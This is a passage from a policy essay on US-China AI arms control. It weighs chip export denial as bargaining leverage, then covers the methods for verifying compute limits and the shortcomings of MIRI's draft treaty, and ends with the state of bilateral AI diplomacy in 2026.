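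Compute therefore resembles the missile launchers limited in 1972 more than it resembles biological weapons. The United States and China could agree on a numerical limit and probably verify much of it, but they would be limiting something they both value highly. Refusing to sell chips may change how much each country wants a limit, and whether the supply chain stays concentrated enough for anyone to count the chips.

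### The case for denial as leverage

Supporters of refusing to sell chips argue that it gives China a reason to accept limits on AI. If Chinese developers had as many good chips as American ones, Beijing could reasonably hope to win the AI race and would have little reason to call it off. If China is short of chips and falling further behind, it would benefit from a limit that also binds the United States. Washington would give away the main thing it has to offer if it sold chips before an agreement, and it could not get them back if the talks failed. Countries usually disarm together as part of a treaty, rather than beforehand.

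The sale of H200s to China illustrates the complaint, because the US government collects a tariff on the chips but China accepts no limit on its AI in return. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States was "literally handing away our advantage", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

Relaxing the controls might also earn little goodwill. Washington has restricted chips since 2022, so most of the diplomatic damage has already happened. After the reversals over the H20, Chinese officials also know that Washington could change its policy again. If so, easing the controls would strengthen Chinese developers without making their government much more trusting.

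History offers some support. Japan accepted the smaller share in 1922, when it could not outbuild the United States, whose economy was many times larger. In 1979 NATO announced that it would put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless negotiations with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived but returned in 1985, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to scrap all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The rise of Mikhail Gorbachev, a reforming Soviet leader, probably mattered at least as much. Still, the deployment did not prevent an agreement, and it gave the United States something to trade.

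NATO told the Soviet Union what it could do to stop the missiles, whereas American chip rules include no steps China could take to get the chips. A threat works only if the other government believes that complying will end the punishment. If Chinese leaders expect Washington to keep the controls whatever they sign, the controls give them no reason to sign anything.

According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments historically did not bargain with export controls. They changed them when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and CoCom largely followed that practice during the Cold War. Washington departed from it when Howard Lutnick linked sales of the H20 chip to Chinese rare earths. American officials have therefore shown that they will trade chip sales for concessions, but they have not yet asked for a limit on AI in return.

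Some supporters of denial would not want to trade the controls away. Anthropic argues that the main task for America and its allies is to avoid squandering their advantage. That is a coherent policy for winning a race, but its supporters cannot also count the controls as a concession to offer in a negotiation. Amodei combines denial with negotiation. The last step of the plan in his essay is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with checks on compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also uses the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

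### The case that denial gets in the way

The opposing argument is that Beijing will never sign an agreement that keeps it in second place. *alesziegler's quick takes*, a set of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects this to the Chinese government's account of its own history. Official accounts describe a "century of humiliation" after the First Opium War, when stronger powers exploited a technologically backward China. A government that bases part of its legitimacy on ending that weakness would find it very hard to accept a permanent American lead in AI. Its leaders have also watched Chinese companies catch up in one industry after another, so they have little reason to think they must accept one.

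On this view, a chip shortage makes China readier to spend whatever it takes to end the shortage, but no readier to sign an agreement. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Chinese officials would rather put up with weaker chips for a time than depend permanently on a supplier that can cut them off. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Chinese developers have found ways to do more with less compute. If so, US leverage shrinks every year, and the United States would do better to use it soon or combine it with other measures.

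Chinese self-sufficiency would also make an agreement harder to check. Today most of the world's advanced chips come from a few factories in friendly countries, so inspectors could use sales records to estimate roughly how many each country has. If China made all its own chips with its own machines, outsiders would have to trust its count or inspect its factories. Each Chinese company that switches from Nvidia to Huawei reduces the number of chips that foreigners can track. But smuggled chips are also hard to count, and China was already working toward self-sufficiency, so the refusal to sell it chips can be blamed only for speeding up that work.

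Beijing objected to Amodei's plan, which combines a slowdown with a chip ban. Stan reports that Beijing called it a Cold War script, and Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Governments often reject an opening offer loudly, so this doesn't prove that China would refuse a better one. But it suggests that a plan to slow everyone down loses credibility in Beijing when the same document asks for measures aimed only at China. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues more generally that when a country's words and actions conflict, foreigners judge it by its actions.

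A few weeks earlier, a social media account that often signals official Chinese thinking had set conditions for talks. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), it said American companies must be subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and the parties must jointly separate real security threats from mere technological competition. Beijing could easily classify a ban on H200s as competition.

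This side's best example also comes from nuclear history. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union refused inspections while the United States kept its monopoly, and tested its own bomb in 1949. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise places the start of the arms-control era after the United States had lost its early advantage and the balance had become unstable.

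Alesziegler asks whether nuclear treaties were possible only after the Soviet Union caught up. In 1963 the two countries banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although the United States was still well ahead. But that treaty applied the same rule to both and did not require the Soviet Union to stay behind. SALT I came only after the Soviets had built more land-based launchers than the Americans. A weaker rival may therefore accept an equal rule, but it is less likely to accept a freeze that keeps it behind.

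Some who share these doubts would keep denial as a threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) agrees that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and concludes that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Beijing would then know how to avoid the punishment, as was the case with NATO's threat. But the threat would be awkward to make now, because the United States has been refusing to sell its best chips for four years. Lifting the controls just to threaten them again would send China many chips that nobody could recover. Washington could more safely hold back its next restrictions, such as the Match Act's limits on chipmaking tools, and impose them if talks failed.

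If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, the president will be unable to offer China Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. A fixed ban can strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully say that only a very good agreement would persuade Congress to change the law. But it gives Chinese officials more reason to believe that nothing they do will make a difference.

### When more pressure helps

The two arguments can both be right at different times, because denial changes what each country expects from a race. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 points and losing it is worth −10, and that an equal limit is worth 2 points to each country. If China's chance of winning is *w*, the race is worth:

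China: 10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) = 20*w* − 10

United States: 10(1 − *w*) − 10*w* = 10 − 20*w*

China prefers the limit when 20*w* − 10 is less than 2, which means its chance of winning is below 60%. The United States prefers it when China's chance is above 40%. Both will therefore sign only if China's chance is between 40% and 60%. If China's chance were 75%, denying it chips until the chance fell to 55% would make an agreement possible. If its chance were already 30%, China would sign but the United States would not, and further denial would only make the United States less willing. Alesziegler makes this point when arguing that the more successfully Americans hold China back, the more they give up by accepting an equal agreement.

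Fear of an accident widens the range of odds at which both countries will sign. If both expect to lose 4 points from the race itself, whoever wins, they will sign when China's chance of winning is anywhere between 20% and 80%. Persuading the two governments that the danger is real could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than changing the supply of chips.

An unequal agreement shifts the range in which both countries will sign. If a limit is worth 4 points to the United States and nothing to China, and the race has no extra downside, both will sign when China's chance is between 30% and 50%. The naval treaty was also unequal. Japan accepted less because it was weaker, and left when its leaders thought they could do better. If China is as determined to avoid second place as Alesziegler and Salib believe, such a limit would leave it much worse off, and the range might disappear.

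The calculation also assumes that both governments agree on *w*, but they may not. Americans who look at the ratio of compute may put China's chance at 20%, while Chinese leaders who look at their country's record in solar panels and electric cars may put it at 70%. Refusing to sell chips would then help if it made Beijing less confident without making Washington more confident, which would be hard to do.

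### What evidence would decide between them

Events in 2026 are only a weak test of whether refusing to sell chips helps arms control. Washington relaxed its chip export rules in January, and Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the May talks ended with nothing signed. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Supporters of denial can say that selling chips achieved nothing. Their opponents can reply that it was hardly a concession, because the licensed chips were still not reaching China in September. President Trump said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", so he was not trying to use the controls to get a limit on AI.

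Negotiations would provide better evidence. If Chinese officials offered to limit training runs in return for relief from chip controls, that would show the controls are useful as leverage. If they rejected a limit even when Washington offered relief, either relief mattered little to them or they distrusted the offer. Asking what else they wanted would help show which explanation was right.

The case against denial would also be stronger if Chinese chip production grew much faster after each new restriction than companies had already planned. If production stayed limited by the supply of memory and foreign chipmaking machines, the United States would have more time to bargain. Since nobody knows how much time is left, a government that claims to be building leverage should be able to say what it would accept in exchange, and by when.

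### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries with a scarce technology can also promise it to countries that accept limits, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A Council on Foreign Relations podcast raised the possibility that the treaty could become a model for AI within two or three years.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections got two things in return. All members recognised each other's right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for it. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Belfield points out that members may export nuclear material and processing equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material there is subject to inspection.

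The bargain has worked fairly well, since only a handful of countries have nuclear weapons today, but it has two lasting weaknesses. Many governments complain that the five nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm, and peaceful technology can help someone build a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

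Amodei proposed something similar in a 2024 essay quoted in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He compared it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI, partly by denying adversaries chips, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would find it better to take the same bargain and stop competing. *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this badly misjudges how a great power would behave. It warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan in a way it would not otherwise have considered if it believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough using chips made there.

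The comparison with the treaty supports the Cairo Review on one point. China is one of the five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, so it has never had to accept the bargain offered to everyone else. A chip agreement modelled on that bargain might suit Brazil or Indonesia, which want chips and are not trying to match the United States, but China would see it as a demotion. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement has this form, and he acknowledges that countries may resent the hierarchy.

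### What an offer of chips might look like

An offer to China would have to set equal limits, as agreements between rivals do, and provide rewards, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Both countries could accept the same ceiling on their largest training runs and the same checks, and the United States could sell China a fixed number of chips as long as China complied. Mueller advises providing rewards continually and making them depend on good behaviour, so that the other side always has something to lose.

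Suppose the United States offered China 400,000 H200s in four equal batches, six months apart, and released each batch only after inspectors had found no violation. If China has about two million H100-equivalents, each batch would add 5% to its present stock. If China broke the agreement after the second batch, it would keep a 10% increase, equal to about three and a half weeks of growth if leading developers double their compute every six months. A million chips sold at the start would be equal to about three and a half months. Because chips age quickly, China would still have reason to want the later batches, which Belfield considers an advantage of using chips as an incentive.

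Selling only certain kinds of chips could reduce the risk further. The Cairo Review suggests easing controls on inference hardware to build confidence. That would help Chinese businesses more than it would help the largest training runs, though it would also let China run more copies of a model that could attack computer networks. Belfield describes chips with limited connections to other chips, which customers could use singly but not combine into a giant cluster. He also describes chips that stop working unless a foreign authority keeps renewing its permission. China would probably refuse those, since its regulators summoned Nvidia over a suspicion that the H20 could be disabled remotely. Renting chips out would also let Washington cut off access, without a hidden switch in China's hardware.

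The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, would object to any such offer. It says China has a long record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. Selling the chips in batches partly answers this objection by limiting what China could gain by cheating before the next inspection, but it does not help if inspectors cannot find the cheating.

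China might also turn the chips down. It held back purchases of the H200 even when the United States permitted them, and if MacCarthy is right about its wish for independence, 400,000 more would not persuade it to limit its most important technology. China would probably be more interested in high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs now, or in advanced lithography machines. The United States could send memory in batches, like chips, but lithography machines would be a much riskier reward. Once China could make enough chips with them, the United States would have little left to withhold if China broke the agreement.

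## Could a limit on compute be checked?

Inspectors could probably check a limit on very large training runs with existing methods, as long as both governments let them into data centres. To check any limit, they need to know how many AI chips a country has, where the chips are and what they are running. Small hidden clusters would be much harder to find, and they become more dangerous as developers learn to train good models with less compute.

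### How many chips exist

New chips are the easiest to count because few factories can make them. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips finer than 14 nanometres. Inspectors there could record each AI chip's serial number and follow it through packaging and assembly to the data centre that installs it. They could also check the count against shipments of high-bandwidth memory. If suppliers shipped eight million stacks for chips that take eight stacks each, and the factories reported only 800,000 chips, another 200,000 would be unaccounted for. China's factories would have to accept the same checks, since the count would otherwise miss Huawei's chips.

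A register of owners would show who has each chip, but it would be hard to complete for chips that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them and attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI used public sources, so governments with access to sales records should do better, but those records won't show where smuggled chips ended up.

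### Where they are

Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can see the power lines, substations and large amounts of cooling equipment they need. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 H100s. A smaller site may look like any other industrial building.

Under an agreement, each government would declare its data centres. Inspectors would then visit them, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say such inspections could begin immediately.

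Chips could also report their location. A server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most five milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. An owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The main weakness is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. If the owner extracts it, another machine can answer in the chip's place.

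In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip tracking in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has since said that Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Even if tracking can catch smugglers, a government with its own laboratories might be able to defeat it.

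### What they are running

An inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but "computations do not leave physical traces" (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the chips while they run, or find a way to trust the owner's records.

One approach is to detect training from the outside, since training and inference use power, memory and networks differently. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, a rate at which it would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. The owners in those tests were not trying to hide their training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier against cloud customers and data centre owners who disguise theirs.

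Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its numbers. For a model with a trillion numbers of two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, while a thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, and inspectors would only need to check the cables, without seeing any code.

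Inspectors could also test the owner's records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and inspectors cannot read the data from it. If they later ask what the chips were doing, the owner has to produce jobs that match the fingerprints. Inspectors could rerun a sample of those jobs, but they would need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

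Finally, the hardware could check whether its owner stays within the limit. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the company designed the counters for finding faults, and a hostile owner could tamper with them. A more secure design puts a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. This processor monitors the data going in and out, counts FLOPs, blocks forbidden jobs, and disables the chip if someone opens the case. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse like this design, which Ammann helped develop, because inspectors would learn only whether the owner had followed the rules.

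### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates 20 methods on a four-step scale, from those that governments could use now to those that are only ideas. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no new science. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret programmes may be further ahead.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chip factories | How many new chips exist | Usable now; full production controls near-term | Misses chips already sold |
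| Register of chips and owners | How many chips exist and who has them | Near-term | Misses smuggled chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Where chips are and what they run | Usable now | Needs many inspectors |
| Monitoring power use | Where large sites are | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Location checks by signal delay | Where each chip is | Near-term | Stolen keys |
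| Recognising training from outside | What chips run | Usable now with honest owners; near-term with dishonest ones | Disguised training |
| Counting FLOPs on the chip | How much computing each chip does | Needs research | Physical tampering |
| Off-switches that need renewed permission | Nothing, but they stop forbidden use | Needs research | Countries fear foreign control |
| Joint approval of each training run by several governments | That all of them agreed to it | Speculative | No prototype |

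The methods that a treaty needs most are generally the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, the hardware would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. Ansari also thinks that chipmaking may become less concentrated by about 2032, or 2036 on a more hopeful view, after which governments would find it harder to make every manufacturer include the hardware.

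Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in 2024, when they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. But in April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had yet manufactured either of the leading designs. Scher and Thiergart's other suggestion, that access can often replace technology, is safer to rely on. Two governments that let each other's inspectors stay in their data centres would not have to wait for a new chip.

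Secure hardware also doesn't have to be impossible to break. A government laboratory could open a single chip, but opening thousands would be slow and would leave evidence. A hidden flaw built into every chip at the factory is a greater danger. China would have reason to fear such a flaw in Nvidia's chips, and the United States would have reason to fear one in Huawei's. Proponents therefore want designs that both countries can publish and inspect.

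### The most complete draft treaty

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep using existing models, but further training of them would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

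Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre. Owners could keep their chips and use them over a network. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

These limits are strict. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the draft would allow, and DeepSeek's V3 model, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model.

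The draft has two weaknesses. The main text gives countries 120 days to bring all covered chips into declared sites, but the timetable in an appendix allows two years to find the smallest clusters. More seriously, a surprise inspection of a suspected site requires the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could veto an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. The two countries would still have their own intelligence agencies to monitor each other, but satellite images don't show what is inside a building.

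### How long a violation would take

A short calculation shows what inspectors would be up against. Suppose again that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that a training run achieves 40% of that. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A thousand chips would therefore reach the draft's limit in about a month. The table gives the times for other clusters, including one of 16 chips, the largest the draft leaves unmonitored. The last column uses a much looser limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is below the earlier estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁷ for one leading training run today.

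| Number of chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 10 months |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need only 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use simpler arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, one unmonitored cluster is too slow to be a practical way to break the ban.

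A looser limit would be far easier to check. A cheat would need about 80,000 chips to reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, and a site that large would be very hard to hide from satellites. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would take only 1,000 chips, which might fit in an ordinary warehouse. Governments that wanted an agreement soon could therefore start with a ceiling near the size of today's largest runs and rely mostly on satellites, sales records and visits. That would leave much dangerous AI development legal, so MIRI's researchers would not be satisfied with it.

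### What START and INF inspectors counted

The two nuclear agreements with the most relevant inspections are the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991, both between the United States and the Soviet Union. The INF Treaty banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, carrying a total of no more than 6,000 warheads.

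Inspectors under the INF Treaty confirmed that the listed missiles had been scrapped and that no new ones were appearing. For 13 years, each country could make short-notice visits, with 20 a year at first, then 15 and finally 10. Inspectors also lived beside one former missile factory in each country. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes x-ray them, but they couldn't go inside the factory.

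START I inspectors counted missiles, bombers and warheads. The two governments told each other where their weapons were and exchanged plans of the sites, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Up to ten times a year, each country could choose one of the other's missiles and count the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. Each country also shared the measurements that its missiles transmitted during test flights.

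Both governments could tolerate these inspections because inspectors had a narrow question to answer at places named in advance, and each side had the same rights. Inspectors at data centres could similarly count chips, read the electricity meter and control the cables at the edge of the building without reading the code. If those checks weren't enough, the owner could switch the chips off, and inspectors could confirm that they had no power without learning any secrets.

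AI inspectors would deal with millions of chips, mostly owned by companies, whereas nuclear inspectors dealt with a few thousand weapons owned by governments. The count of chips could be less exact, though, because one hidden chip is harmless, while a hidden missile could destroy a city.

Timing is a bigger problem. A country could not build a new missile force between two inspections, but it could break the draft's limit by running 10,000 chips over a long weekend. In the simple model of a race from earlier, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter cheating, but only if detection came before the cheater had gained much. Inspectors would therefore need to watch large data centres all the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this at nuclear sites, where it has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

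Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse add that nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around a country's breakout time, but nobody can predict as well when a training run will produce a dangerous ability.

### Chips already sold or hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the limit became tighter, the system would first fail at finding hidden chips. Inspectors could still track new chips and watch declared ones, because they handle each chip individually. But a smaller hidden cluster is harder to tell apart from everything else in a city.

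The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If inspectors found 99% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, the other 202,000 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours, assuming they worked as fast as H100s. Even a thousand chips, or 0.005% of the total, could do it in a month. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, also warns in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect.

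To address this, the draft would have governments search for chips in several ways at once, starting with the largest sites. They would check sales records, pay people to hand in chips and interview the technicians who build data centres. They would also investigate factories that use unusual amounts of power, such as aluminium smelters, in case someone had converted one into a data centre. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 quite difficult, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000.

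The proposal relies heavily on whistleblowers to expose a secret government project, and would offer them and their families asylum. Whistleblowers are more useful for deterring such a project than for detecting it. A hidden data centre needs engineers, electricians and researchers, any of whom might talk. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and 17 years passed between the signing of the ban and the defection of a senior scientist who described the programme to the West.

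Time would help a little, because chips wear out and a hidden stock would shrink if inspectors could stop anyone from adding to it. That is a reason to begin tracking new chips well before any agreement, which a government could do without accepting any limit on its own AI.

### Better methods and scattered chips

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed limit on FLOP becomes outdated. Barnett gives estimates of improvement that range from 3 times to 60 times a year. After two years at the lowest rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. At the highest rate, it would achieve what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷, as much as a leading run uses today. Governments could leave the limit unchanged for several years at the lowest rate, but at the highest it would be almost worthless within two years.

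The limit could be lowered as training becomes more efficient. The draft would let the head of its technical body lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink too. If training efficiency tripled each year, a 16-chip cluster limit would fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years, so inspectors would soon be looking for single computers. The only other way to preserve the limit is to slow the research that makes training more efficient, and the draft would ban much of that research.

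A developer could also split a forbidden run among many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips, about 1,000 chips in all, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if they worked together perfectly. At the draft's estimate of $500,000 per cluster, they would cost about $32 million, a small sum for a government. In practice, slow connections between the sites would delay the run. But Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on computers on different continents, and that one such project exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. If these methods keep improving, within a decade large training runs could stop being easy to detect.

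The draft treats clusters that work on the same job as one cluster, and forbids owners to divide their chips to avoid the rules. Inspectors would still have to discover that the clusters were connected. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models don't fit on clusters with little memory, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A skilled adversary might disguise the traffic, so intelligence agencies would have to help detect it.

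All these rules concern training. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor inference as well, and they could never be sure that a rival had deleted every copy. The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to help much in building superintelligence. That assumption is much weaker now that American companies use AI to help develop the next models and the best models can break into well-defended networks. An agreement signed today would probably need some checks on what the largest data centres use their models for, and the methods for this are less developed than those for checking training.

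### Military secrets

Inspections could expose a company's designs or a government's military plans. The problem is worst in data centres that belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. If governments exempted these sites, they would suspect each other of training forbidden models there, and a single exempt site with 10,000 chips could train one in three days. If they opened the sites to normal inspection, foreign officials might learn which targets the models were being used to study.

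*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes different checks for sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and less access for foreigners. Slow cables and power meters would suit these sites because neither involves reading code. Secure hardware would be better, but it doesn't exist. Governments could also separate military chips used for inference from those used for training, and accept stricter checks only on the training chips. Scher and colleagues admit that countries may see special treatment as unfair.

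The draft is more demanding for ordinary companies, whose secrets are commercial. A developer would have to show American and Chinese officials its training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could not take copies, but they could remember what they had read. A simpler agreement that only limited the size of runs would avoid much of this exposure, because inspectors would need to know only how much computing the chips had done, not what it was for.

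### Research that needs few chips

A ban on research would be the hardest rule to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Developers had worked out about half of the improvements with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world.

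Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers still need a bigger cluster at the next stage to find out which are worth using. Inspectors could watch for those tests. The number of people who can advance the field is also fairly small, probably in the tens of thousands.

Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, most of which concern people more than machines. Inspectors could interview researchers, work inside the main AI companies or use software to look for forbidden methods in their code. Governments could pay for information, as the American financial regulator does by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher guesses that a legal ban alone would reduce the banned research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it is little help in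 predicting what would happen if a government secretly ordered its researchers to continue.

Some of these methods would seriously intrude on people's lives. They include monitoring researchers' work computers, tracking where they are employed and giving them lie-detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. A system that relies on watching people would also lose much of its value if AI took over most of the research, because a copy of a model is far easier to hide than a scientist.

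## Would Washington and Beijing agree to a limit, and keep to it?

Even if inspectors could check a limit, both governments would have to sign it, and neither appears to have proposed one. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these commitments limits compute or changes which chips may be exported or imported.

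### What they have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI risks in May 2024, in Geneva, and issued no joint statement. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. It included no provision for inspections, and an AI system could still sort warnings of an attack or recommend a launch.

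The next agreement grew out of trade negotiations. In September 2026 Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) from the state broadcaster CCTV. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, with three sentences on AI. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November and open a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

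The two accounts differ even on what to call the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use President Trump's term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's list uses "AI". More seriously, Berkowitz points out that nobody has said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

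It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders met on 19 November, but five days later Abiri still described the next round as due that month (Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

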